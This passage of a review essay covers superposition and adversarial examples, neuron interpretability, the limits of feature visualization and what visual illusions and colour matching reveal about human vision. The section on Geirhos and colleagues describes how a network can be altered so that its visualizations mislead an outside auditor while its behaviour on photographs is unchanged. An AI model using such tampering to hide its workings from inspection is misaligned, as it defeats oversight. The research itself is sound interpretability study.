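| Dimensions in the bottleneck | Correlation between predicted and measured pattern | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
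| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

The prediction works best in a network that classifies poorly. Part of the agreement also follows from the geometry, because with only two dimensions for ten classes, almost any movement that raises one class and lowers another will shift the other eight in roughly the predicted way. The table is good evidence that overlaps shape the side effects of an attack, but weaker evidence that they make the attack possible.

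A network may use far fewer dimensions than it has, even without a deliberate bottleneck. The researchers trained vision transformers with 384 dimensions before the class scores. As they increased weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. An ordinary training choice can produce the same pattern as a narrow bottleneck.

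Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. In the artificial task, superposition was enough to create adversarial examples. But a network can have other weaknesses, and a search exploits whichever one needs the smallest change. The linear cat-and-dog classifier computes only one score, so no features share space in it, yet small changes to many pixels still fool it. Searches also found successful attacks on the vision transformers when ten classes had ten dimensions, although earlier layers may have contained superposition that this test could not detect.

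### Cleaner neurons than expected

In late 2026 several researchers reported that individual neurons are easier to interpret than most of the field had believed. In language models, these neurons are the units inside the MLP layers. Earlier studies had found polysemantic neurons, which respond to seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers had taken such neurons as a sign of superposition.

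In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the exact share depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

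Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supported the claim with tests on a related model. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others, although some were genuinely polysemantic. Owen Lewis, a co-author of the paper, had joined Gorton a year earlier in arguing for the superposition explanation of adversarial examples.

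In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to seemingly unrelated prompts about a password cracker and the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Individual facts were still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do.

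The most serious challenge to the superposition explanation of attacks comes from image classifiers. Cammarata trained improved versions of the classifier InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts instead of packing unrelated ones together. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds. Gorton and Lewis's toy networks could not do this, because their 100 features were independent and shared no broader concept. Such networks may therefore use more superposition than real classifiers do.

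Clean neurons do not rule out superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. Two features at right angles can each activate the same two neurons, making both neurons polysemantic without any interference between the features. Conversely, a layer of clean neurons may read from and write to a part of the network where features are more crowded.

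In a transformer, that part is likely to be the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects this compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) argues that even if researchers identified every feature perfectly, the features would still interact through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep all their connections separate. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers had found many apparent connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Such a connection has no effect on ordinary text, but an attack that activated the first feature might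 exploit it.

The class directions that Stevinson and colleagues studied can also overlap even if every neuron is easy to interpret. In a classifier with 1,000 classes and 512 final activations, they must overlap.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges the readout equation in a different way. The equation assumes that activations are sums of features and that a longer step in a feature's direction means more of that feature. Hewitt used gradients to find a single direction that produced four different behaviours when added to a language model's activations at four different strengths. In another experiment, two directions each produced one behaviour, but their sum produced an unrelated third. Readout by projection is therefore only an approximation and may fail for some directions or large changes. These directions also came from an optimization,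 so the model may never use them on ordinary text. Hewitt replies that no one has shown that directions found by other methods are more natural.

The strength of activations also matters. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied on each pass through the model raised its average prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

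These measurements show how much weak activations matter on ordinary text, where their effects may largely cancel. The interference explanation is about a search that makes many small effects add up, as with the 50 features that each moved by only 0.05. A neuron can have one clear function when it is strongly active and still contribute to an error through weak activations that otherwise hardly matter.

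## The case that optimized inputs do not explain ordinary processing

An optimized input may make a network do something it never does with a photograph. This possibility casts doubt on an assumption shared by the explanations based on predictive patterns and on superposition, that a successful search provides information about how the network normally works. The same doubt applies to optimized text and to visual illusions. The most detailed evidence comes from feature visualization, the search for images that strongly activate a chosen unit.

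### What researchers hoped to learn from feature visualization

Researchers can learn what a unit responds to by looking through a dataset for the images that activate it most. In 2009 Erhan, Bengio and colleagues proposed searching all possible images instead, by following the gradient of the unit's activation. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains, this generally finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve, even if a very different image would activate the unit more.

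Erhan and colleagues hoped the optimized input could be a "good first-order representation of what a unit is doing" (quoted in Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *Don't trust your eyes*). But they doubted that units in higher layers would still have a simple representation once images became large.

*Feature Visualization* was more optimistic, arguing that optimization separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies the causes. If most photographs of wheels also contain cars, those photographs can't show whether a unit responds to the wheel or to the whole car. An image optimized from noise doesn't need to include the car if a wheel is enough to activate the unit. In their announcement of the article, the developers wrote that they could visualize what every neuron in GoogLeNet detects, from edges in the early layers to parts of objects in the later ones.

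The developers also knew that a single image could be misleading. The visualization of one unit looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they made the search produce several different images, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. They wrote that feature visualization would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself.

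If the constraints that make the pictures recognizable are very strong, the search can return almost only realistic pictures, which again contain the accompanying objects that optimization was supposed to remove.

### Networks with misleading visualizations

Geirhos and colleagues first asked whether someone could change a network's visualizations without changing how it processes photographs. They altered GoogLeNet (Inception-V1) so that a unit could respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a donut.

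The trick works because a visualization depends only on how the unit responds to the images the search passes through, from the initial noise to the finished picture. None of these images looks like a photograph. A network can therefore follow one rule for photographs and another for the search images, and tests on photographs will not reveal the second rule. The researchers trained a small classifier to tell the two kinds of image apart, which it did with 99.49% accuracy, and made the unit's behaviour depend on the classifier's output.

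They could shuffle the visualizations of the whole last layer by repeating this for every unit in it. They could also make a unit's visualization show any picture they liked, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They achieved a similar result in another network, ResNet-50, without a classifier. Visualizations usually push a unit's activation far above the level that any photograph produces. They added computations that were inactive below that level and dominated above it. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy on photographs did not change. Adversarial training offered little protection. In a network trained that way, a version of this method lowered accuracy only from 63.9% to 63.8%.

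These experiments prove that visualizations can be completely unrelated to ordinary behaviour, but not that this happens in networks nobody has tampered with. The immediate concern is for an outside auditor, such as a regulator, who has to examine a model that someone else trained. But Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who knows about a particular trick can easily detect it. In the altered Inception-V1, for example, the original feather and donut units keep their visualizations.

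### Comparing visualizations with photographs

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether an unaltered network has a similar problem by comparing the activations that visualizations and photographs produce across the layers of Inception-V1. They used visualizations of units in the last layer because each of these units represents one known class. They reasoned that if the visualization of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

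They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation. For a given layer, they ranked all the units by their activation for one image, ranked them again for another image, and checked how well the two rankings agreed. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

The raw scores are hard to interpret, because two photographs of the same class do not activate a layer in exactly the same way, and even photographs of different classes have something in common. The researchers therefore rescaled each layer's score:

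normalized similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class, s_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. Suppose that in some layer the average correlation is 0.5 between two cat photographs and 0.3 between a cat photograph and an airplane photograph. If cat visualizations and cat photographs have an average correlation of 0.4, the normalized similarity is 0.5. If their correlation is 0.3, the normalized similarity is 0, which means the visualizations resemble cat photographs no more than airplane photographs do.

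The normalized similarity was close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a useful visualization might differ from photographs in low-level details such as edges. But the low scores extended into middle layers, where researchers had used visualizations to identify units for parts of objects.

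Ordinary unfamiliarity is not enough to explain why the visualizations scored badly. The researchers also tested two other sets of photographs, one with new pictures of the ImageNet classes and one, called NINCO, with only objects from outside those classes. In both sets, two photographs of the same class activated the network far more similarly than a visualization and an ImageNet photograph did, except in the last few layers. However, visualizations may simply be much more unfamiliar than the photographs in either set.

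Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Their measurements support a narrower conclusion, because the correlation covers every unit in a layer, including those that have no effect on the "cat" score. A visualization might activate the few units that matter for cats in the usual way, yet the correlation could still be near zero because the image lacks a normal background and layout. Testing this would require an intervention, such as switching off the units that the visualization activates and checking whether the network still recognizes photographs of cats.

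The comparison also covered only ten classes in one network, and only units in the last layer, whereas researchers mostly use visualizations to study units whose role they don't know. Even a high score would not show that a visualization explains a unit correctly. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where all cows stand on grass. A realistic visualization of a cow on grass would score high but wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows.

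### Why a peak does not determine the rest of a function

Visualization finds where a unit's activation peaks. Understanding the unit also requires knowing how strongly it activates for other images, which the peak alone does not determine.

A unit whose only input is a single pixel shows why. Suppose the pixel's brightness x runs from 0 to 1, and visualization has produced the lowest activation, 0, at x = 0.2 and the highest, 1, at x = 0.8. Function A stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.8 and stays there. Function B starts rising at x = 0.2, reaches 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there.

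| Brightness x | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Function B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions fit what the visualization found, but at x = 0.5 one is at its minimum and the other at its maximum. A guess of 0.5 would be wrong by 0.5 in both cases, and any other guess would be further off for one of the two. (Bending the flat parts slightly would make 0.2 and 0.8 the only lowest and highest points, with almost no effect on the values at 0.5.)

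Geirhos and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let f be a function that assigns every possible image an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that visualization works perfectly and returns the images with the lowest and highest activations, x_min and x_max, and their activations, f_min and f_max. A decoder D is any rule, including a person's judgement, that uses these four results to predict f(x) for every image x.

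One simple decoder always guesses the midpoint between f_min and f_max, so it is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no decoder can guarantee anything better. For any decoder D and any function f in a given class, the class also contains a function f′ with exactly the same visualization results, such that for at least one image x

| f′(x) − D(x) | ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

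This holds for neural networks, piecewise linear functions, and monotonic functions. A second theorem shows that the decoder isn't even guaranteed to tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Visualization completely determines only very simple functions, such as a constant function or a straight-line function of a single input. If the function's steepness has a known and sufficiently low limit, a decoder may be able to tell which extreme f(x) is closer to, but it still cannot reliably predict f(x) itself. For convex (bowl-shaped) functions, the proof shows only that the error can reach a quarter of the range, so a decoder may be able to do better than guessing the midpoint.

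Optimized inputs can fail to identify even a linear function of two inputs. Suppose p and q are pixels between 0 and 1, and compare the function p with the function 1 − q. Both reach their maximum of 1 when p is 1 and q is 0, and their minimum of 0 when p is 0 and q is 1. When both pixels are 1, however, the first function gives 1 and the second gives 0. The linear cat-and-dog classifier had the same problem, since an attack with a fixed limit per pixel revealed the signs of the weights but not their sizes. Geirhos and colleagues note that a different constraint on the search could remove the ambiguity for linear functions. For example, if the search limits the overall length of the change instead of the change to each pixel, the best change is proportional to the weights.

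### Whether visualizations help people predict activations

The theorem leaves open how well people can predict what activates the units of a real network. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested this on channels in Inception-V1. A channel is a group of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. In the main experiment, ten participants saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then had to choose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

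Participants chose correctly 82% of the time when they had visualizations made by the 2017 method as references. Guessing would give 50%, and participants with no references did little better than that. The visualizations therefore contain information about how the network responds to photographs, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of the layer comparison.

But strongly and weakly activating photographs from the dataset worked even better. With these as references, participants were right 92% of the time, gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster on average, and felt more confident. In a second experiment with 23 participants, people who saw only one reference image were also more accurate with photographs (73% versus about 65%). People with experience of such networks did no better than others. Photographs also worked better on channels selected for having clear visualizations,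 so the result was not due to a poor choice of channels.

Borowski and colleagues argue that predicting responses to photographs is the right test, even if it might give other photographs an unfair advantage as a guide, because the aim is to explain how the network responds to natural inputs. They made the task easy on purpose by choosing pairs of photographs with extremely different activations, so the 82% is closer to an upper limit than to what people would achieve with typical photographs.

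This task doesn't test the main argument for optimization, that it separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. If a unit responds to wheels, a participant who thinks it responds to whole cars may still pick the right photograph when the wheels are on a car. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, and covered a different part of each with a square. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. To do this reliably, they needed to know which part of the photograph caused the activation.

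The study had 323 online participants, each of whom saw one kind of reference image or none. They had the following accuracies:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Visualizations | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and visualizations | 66–67% |

Visualizations helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. Participants without references could beat chance because some parts of a photograph are more likely to matter for any unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible was correct 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the participants, so carelessness can't explain the low scores.

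The squares had a fixed size and often could not cover exactly the part that mattered, which may have hidden some of what people had learned. Still, if visualizations isolated causes better than photographs do, they should have helped people more in this task, and they did not.

### Adding photographs and natural statistics

Defenders of visualization can reply that it should not be used alone. The dog-fur example shows how photographs can correct a misleading picture, and Geirhos and colleagues also recommend using both, with visualizations suggesting explanations but not confirming them. *Probing the Probes* (2025) follows this approach for directions that represent human concepts, such as "boat" or "horse". The optimized images were consistent with the dataset examples that best matched each direction.

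Agreement of this kind makes a gross error less likely, but it is a limited test. In the experiment with covered photographs, people who saw both kinds of reference did no better than people who saw only one. The theorem also extends to dataset examples, because two functions can share their ten most activating photographs and behave differently on the rest. Other researchers have also found ways to alter a network so that its most activating photographs are misleading.

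Looking only at a feature's strongest responses can also give a poor idea of when it is normally active. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualized features inside a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many steps. For one feature, the strongest visualization came from a stage when the feature was active less often.

Another response is to change what the search optimizes. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of reference images instead of maximizing an activation. The references are photographs of the class being studied or, for an inner unit, the image patches that activate it most. The method sorts the activations of each channel in several layers from lowest to highest, then adjusts a new image until its sorted activations match those of the references. An image that repeats the same pattern everywhere has too many high activations,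 so the search moves away from it. For inner units, the method also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit under study, so that grass behind a bird doesn't appear in the image generated for a beak detector.

The resulting images are much easier to recognize. When shown its own class visualizations, ResNet-50 assigned 21.3% of those made by the 2017 method to the intended class, compared with 99.9% of those made by VITAL. CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, correctly classified 6.7% of the 2017 method's images and 66.6% of VITAL's, close to its 69.1% on real photographs. In a study, 58 people also rated VITAL's images as a better match for the class name or the reference images, and described them more accurately in their own words.

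The 21.3% figure is further evidence against the older visualizations, since the network usually scored another class higher even on images optimized to raise the intended class's score. Görgün and colleagues think irrelevant features in these images mislead the network.

It is less clear that VITAL explains the network better. The search copies the statistics of photographs, so its images should look like photographs and score well on measures of realism. They should probably also do better in the layer comparison, because the method optimizes something close to what that comparison measures. But copying photographs can also bring back objects that merely appear alongside whatever activates the unit. The extra weighting for inner units is meant to prevent this, but its success depends on correctly estimating which activations matter. The 58-person study tested whether people could recognize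 what an image showed, not whether they could predict what would activate a unit.

### Recovering known selectivities from a brain model

The most favourable recent evidence comes from a model whose correct answers were partly known in advance. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applied visualization to TRIBE v2, a network that predicts activity across the human brain from the activations of a separate video model. Its training did not specify that one brain area responds most strongly to faces or that another responds to motion.

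Bladon and Bent optimized still images for seven areas. Each search raised the predicted activity in the target area and lowered the average elsewhere, because maximizing the target alone tended to activate many areas at once. They repeated every search five times from different random starting points and used the same settings for all areas.

For V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the search produced small oriented edges, which neurons there are known to prefer. The patterns became larger and more organized for later areas up to V4. The images for the fusiform face area contained eyes, noses and mouths. Those for MT, an area that responds to motion, had streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, even though the search could only produce still images. For an area that responds to scenes, the search produced parallel straight lines, which the researchers declined to call buildings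 or landscapes.

These results show that extreme inputs can reveal roughly what a system responds to, but are a less reliable guide to how strongly it responds to ordinary inputs. The optimized face image gave a predicted activity of 0.339 in the face area, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. A line drawing of a face gave 0.039 and random noise gave −0.020. The comparison used only one photograph and one drawing, but it suggests that the search went well beyond the normal range.

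The image with the highest predicted activity was also not clearly the most face-like. When the search was run in colour, predicted activity rose slightly, to 0.343, partly because of fine texture that resembled an adversarial attack and was unrelated to faces. Anyone who treated the highest-scoring image as the best description of the area would have included that texture in the description.

Bladon and Bent judged the images by eye and knew what each area was supposed to prefer, which makes it easier to see a face or motion in an ambiguous pattern. The lines for the scene area, for example, would be much harder to interpret without that knowledge. The images are also based on the model's predictions, and the researchers did not show them to people to check whether the brain responds as predicted.

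### Whether a guarantee for every function is a fair demand

The theorem about peaks rules out a guarantee that covers every function in a broad class, but few methods could offer one. Even a million photographs with known activations do not determine a unit's activation for the next photograph without some assumption about the function. The theorem therefore shows that visualization needs such assumptions, but not that it is worse than other kinds of evidence.

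The theorem is also less informative about trained networks than it may appear. One of its classes consists of networks trained to minimize their error, but the proof allows any training data that would produce the function it needs, and does not consider networks trained on real photographs. The theorem also counts the error on the worst possible image, which could be an arrangement of pixels that no camera would record, whereas an explanation of ordinary processing needs to be right about ordinary images.

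Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, but note that their counterexamples are very simple functions, much like A and B above, so one can't dismiss them as too strange for a network to learn. Whether training on real images often produces such functions is an open problem. The 82% accuracy in the first prediction study suggests that the optimized images for many units in Inception-V1 are not misleading in this way, at least when the photographs differ greatly in activation. The small benefit in the study with covered photographs suggests that what people learn from the optimized images is shallow.

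How strict the standard should be also depends on who built the network. A regulator examining a company's model has reason to care about the worst case, because the company could have chosen a network with misleading visualizations. A researcher studying a network from ordinary training mainly needs to know how often visualizations mislead in networks of that kind, which experiments can measure.

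Researchers may also be able to tell which units have trustworthy visualizations. If simpler functions are easier to understand from their peaks, people should predict activations better for units that behave more linearly. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units for which an earlier study had measured how well people could predict activations. They started searches from photographs that strongly activated each unit and measured how sharply the direction of the search turned. Units whose searches turned less in the first steps were easier for people to predict, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the human score. They found no significant relationship between the human score and how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, and they regard the evidence as preliminary.

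## Visual illusions as evidence about human vision: for and against

Vision scientists inferred mechanisms from errors long before anyone tried this with neural networks. They could not read out the internal variables of a living person's eyes and brain, so they looked for things people see wrongly and asked what kind of system would make those errors. This worked well for colour vision. It has been much less conclusive for the best-known illusions, such as lines of equal length that look unequal, and some vision scientists doubt that these illusions reveal much about normal sight.

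### Errors as clues to unconscious inference

In 1866 the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz described seeing as a form of unconscious inference. The image at the back of the eye is ambiguous, because a small object nearby can produce the same image as a large object far away. The image also does not show other properties that matter to people, such as whether something is heavy, hot or edible. Helmholtz proposed that people fill these gaps with knowledge from past experience, without noticing. Their conclusions are usually right but can be wrong when an object or scene is unusual.

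The British psychologist Richard Gregory argued in *Knowledge in perception and illusion* (1997) that systematic errors can reveal the knowledge and rules that vision uses. Correct perception is less informative because several explanations usually fit it. Someone who sees that a real face bulges outwards may be using the differences between the two eyes' images, the shading, or the knowledge that faces bulge outwards, since all three lead to the same answer. With the inside of a hollow mask, the knowledge about faces leads to the wrong answer, while the differences between the eyes' images still indicate the right one.

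People see the hollow mask as a normal, convex face, and even with both eyes open they do so until they are within about a metre of it. That distance gives a rough measure of how much the assumption that faces are convex counts against the signals from the eyes. People also tend to see any object as convex, but the effect is strongest for a typical face and weaker when the mask is upside down, which suggests that knowledge of faces plays a part. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow preferred a different explanation, based on redundancies in the signals from the eyes.

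The mask still looks convex to people who know it is hollow. Gregory concludes that the knowledge used in perception is largely separate from what people consciously believe, perhaps because perception has to work in a fraction of a second.

Some failures are evidence of a physical structure rather than an assumption. *Understanding human perception by human-made illusions* (Carbon, 2014) describes a demonstration in which a person closes the left eye and looks at an X with the right eye from about 40 cm away. At a certain distance, a black disc to the right of the X disappears because its image falls on a patch of the retina that has no light receptors. People see no hole there because the visual system fills the gap with a plausible continuation of the surroundings. The disc's disappearance is evidence of both the missing receptors and the filling-in, and anatomists can check independently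 that the receptors are missing.

Gregory adds that illusions are evidence about vision only once researchers have explained and classified them, because two illusions can look alike but have different causes. In the café wall illusion, the parallel lines of mortar between staggered rows of dark and light tiles appear to slope. The effect disappears when the mortar is brighter than the light tiles or darker than the dark ones, so Gregory attributes it to an early stage that processes differences in brightness. Other distortions of lines and angles do not depend on brightness in this way, and he attributes many of them to misapplied rules about perspective. Finding this difference required an experiment that changed one property of the figure at a time, because an observer could not see it just by looking at the figures.

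### Gregory's size-scaling explanation

The Müller-Lyer figure consists of two lines of equal length with a pair of short fins at each end. The line whose fins spread outwards looks longer than the line whose fins fold back along it. In the Ponzo figure, two equal horizontal lines lie one above the other between two lines that converge towards the top, and the upper one looks slightly longer. Gregory's *Perceptual illusions and brain models* (1968) explains both as side effects of size constancy, people's ability to see an object as roughly the same size when it moves further away.

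An object's image in the eye shrinks in proportion to its distance. To recover the object's size, vision has to compensate:

perceived size ∝ image size × distance used for scaling

If two lines produce retinal images of the same length but vision scales one for a distance 10% greater, that line will look 10% longer. In the Ponzo figure, the converging lines resemble receding parallel tracks, so vision scales up the upper line more. In the Müller-Lyer figure, the outward fins resemble the far corner of a room and the inward fins resemble the near corner of a building. This scaling would be correct for real tracks and corners, but it distorts lines on a flat page.

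One difficulty is that the figures look flat. Gregory suspected that the visible texture of the paper was overriding the impression of depth, so he made the Müller-Lyer figure glow in a dark room and had people look at it with one eye. Most then saw it as a real corner. To measure the depth they saw, he had 20 observers view figures with various fin angles, and placed a small movable light, visible to both eyes, at the apparent distance of different parts of each figure. The same people also judged the figures on an ordinary textured background, by adjusting a separate line until it looked as long as the line in the figure. When the fins were at right angles to the line, there was no apparent depth and no illusion. Across the other angles, the size of the illusion correlated with the apparent depth at above 0.9.

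This result is striking because the two measurements came from different viewing conditions. But the angle of the fins affected both, so they could have risen together without one causing the other.

Gregory also tested whether apparent distance can change perceived size when the image in the eye stays the same. After a bright flash, people see an after-image that looks almost twice as large on a wall twice as far away. But the wall's image in the eye changes with distance, which might explain the effect. Gregory therefore used a Necker cube, an outline drawing of a cube that seems to switch between two orientations. When the cube glowed in the dark, whichever face looked further away also looked larger, although the image in the eye had not changed.

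On ordinary paper, however, a Necker cube switches with no noticeable change in size, while the Müller-Lyer illusion works well. Gregory proposed two kinds of scaling to account for both. One follows the depth that people see, and the other responds directly to depth cues such as perspective, even when people see no depth. The second kind makes the theory harder to refute, because it no longer counts as evidence against the theory if people see the figure as flat.

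The theory also predicts that the distortions should disappear when people see the figures in true depth. If a real far corner and a real near corner produce the same images as the two halves of the Müller-Lyer figure, the far edge must be physically longer, so a person who sees it as longer is correct. Gregory reported in 1997 that the distortions do disappear. He also took differences between cultures as a sign that people learn which features to use for scaling, along with the case of a man who had been blind since infancy, regained his sight as an adult, and experienced almost none of these illusions.

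If Gregory is right, such illusions are evidence about the visual system's strategy, not about the nerve cells that carry it out. He expected similar illusions in any efficiently designed "seeing machine", because the errors come from the problem of recovering objects from images. An explanation of the Müller-Lyer figure could therefore be correct without showing how the brain does the scaling.

### What colour matching revealed

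Colour matching is the best example of learning about a mechanism from a failure. The failure is that people cannot distinguish certain pairs of different lights, the original metamers. For example, a suitable mixture of red and green light looks the same as pure yellow light, although the mixture contains no yellow wavelengths.

In a standard colour-matching experiment, a person looks at a small disc with a test light in one half and a mixture of red, green and blue lights, called primaries, in the other. The person adjusts the intensities of the three primaries until the two halves look identical. Sometimes this works only if one primary moves to the test side, in which case researchers record its intensity as negative. With this convention, people with normal colour vision can match any test light, as long as no primary can itself be matched by the other two. Colour matching is also very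 nearly linear. As Brainard and Stockman explain in *Colorimetry*, two matching lights still match when both become twice as intense, and adding one pair of matching lights to another produces a new match.

The explanation lies in the cones, the receptors used for daytime vision. A cone is more likely to absorb light of some wavelengths than others, but every photon it absorbs has the same effect, whatever its wavelength. A dim light at a wavelength the cone is sensitive to can therefore produce the same output as a brighter light at a wavelength it is less sensitive to. Colour vision depends on comparing the outputs of three types of cone, which are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths (L, M and S).

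The algebra is short. Describe a light by a list s of its power at n wavelengths, and put the three cone types' sensitivities at those wavelengths into the rows of a table C with three rows and n columns. The three cone responses are

r = Cs

Two lights s₁ and s₂ match when they produce the same responses:

Cs₁ = Cs₂, or equivalently C(s₁ − s₂) = 0

If n is 31, for example, a light has 31 values but produces only three responses. That leaves 28 independent ways to change the light without changing the responses, as long as the power at each wavelength stays at or above zero.

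Let M be any invertible 3 × 3 transformation, meaning one that mixes the three responses in a way that can be undone, and suppose a different visual system has the sensitivities MC. If Cs₁ = Cs₂, then multiplying both sides by M gives MCs₁ = MCs₂, and multiplying by the inverse of M gives back the first equation. The two systems therefore have exactly the same matches, so no matching experiment on normal observers can tell them apart.

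A simplified system with two receptor types and three wavelengths shows how different the candidates can be. Receptors A and B make up one possible eye, and P and Q make up another, with P = A + B and Q = A + 2B:

| Receptor | Sensitivity to green | Sensitivity to yellow | Sensitivity to red | Response to green and red together | Response to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
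| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

In both eyes, one unit of green plus one unit of red matches one unit of yellow. Every other match is also the same in both eyes, even though A does not respond to red at all, while P and Q each respond to all three colors.

Matching thus shows how many independent numbers vision keeps about a light, and which differences between lights it discards. It does not determine the sensitivity of each receptor. By itself, it also doesn't show that the loss happens in the receptors, since an eye with four types of cone would produce the same kind of matches if a later stage reduced their signals to three. One clue that the loss happens early is that matching lights generally still match when their surroundings change, though their apparent colour may change a great deal.

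Colour-blind observers helped resolve the ambiguity. Many are dichromats, who need only two primaries to match any light. Researchers assumed that dichromats lack one type of cone and have normal cones of the other two types. Dichromats should then accept every match that a normal observer accepts, plus others. If someone without L cones confuses two lights that a normal observer can distinguish, the lights must differ only in their effect on the L cones.

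In the simplified system, a person with only receptor A needs equal amounts of green and yellow for a match, while a person with only receptor P needs twice as much green as yellow. Their matches can therefore distinguish between two theories that normal observers' matches cannot.

For human vision, the unknown 3 × 3 transformation contains nine numbers. Brainard and Stockman set one to zero because S cones do not respond to the long-wavelength red primary. Three more are unnecessary if only the shape of each sensitivity curve matters, not its overall height. Comparisons with dichromats can supply the remaining five. Geneticists later made the assumption about missing cones much more secure by identifying the genes for the light-sensitive pigments, so researchers can now select observers known to fit it.

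In 1986 Schnapf, Baylor and colleagues provided an independent check by recording the electrical current from single cones. They found three types, and the measured sensitivities quantitatively predicted people's colour matches, as Wandell recounts in a lecture. Such a comparison has to allow for the lens and a yellow pigment in the retina, which also affect the matches because they filter light before it reaches the cones.

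In *Foundations of Vision*, Wandell (1995) treats this combination of physical calculation, biological experiment and behaviour as a standard of proof for the rest of vision science. He also notes that researchers understand linear systems much better than nonlinear ones, which is a large part of why colour matching worked so well. Because matches are additive, researchers can predict the matches for every other light from a limited set of measurements, whereas they can predict little about other drawings from a measurement of the Müller-Lyer illusion. However, colour matching does not predict what colour two lights will appear, only whether they will look the same.

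### Rogers's objections

Brian Rogers, a vision scientist at Oxford, accepts the explanation of colour matching but denies that it involves an illusion. In *When is an illusion not an illusion* (2022), he argues that once researchers understand an effect of this kind, they regard it as "just how the system works". Nobody calls it an illusion when a light is too dim to see, although the perception doesn't match the light. Rogers sorts most supposed illusions into three groups: normal consequences of the visual system's design, such as these; exact imitations of ordinary scenes; and displays that lack the information people normally use.

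The Ames room is an imitation of a normal rectangular room. One far corner is much further away than the other, and the wall is taller there, so both corners look equally high through a peephole. The light reaching the peephole is the same as the light from a rectangular room. People see a rectangular room, as would any camera or machine in the same position. Rogers concludes that the room's true shape is irrelevant, and that the useful question is why people see rectangular rooms as rectangular.

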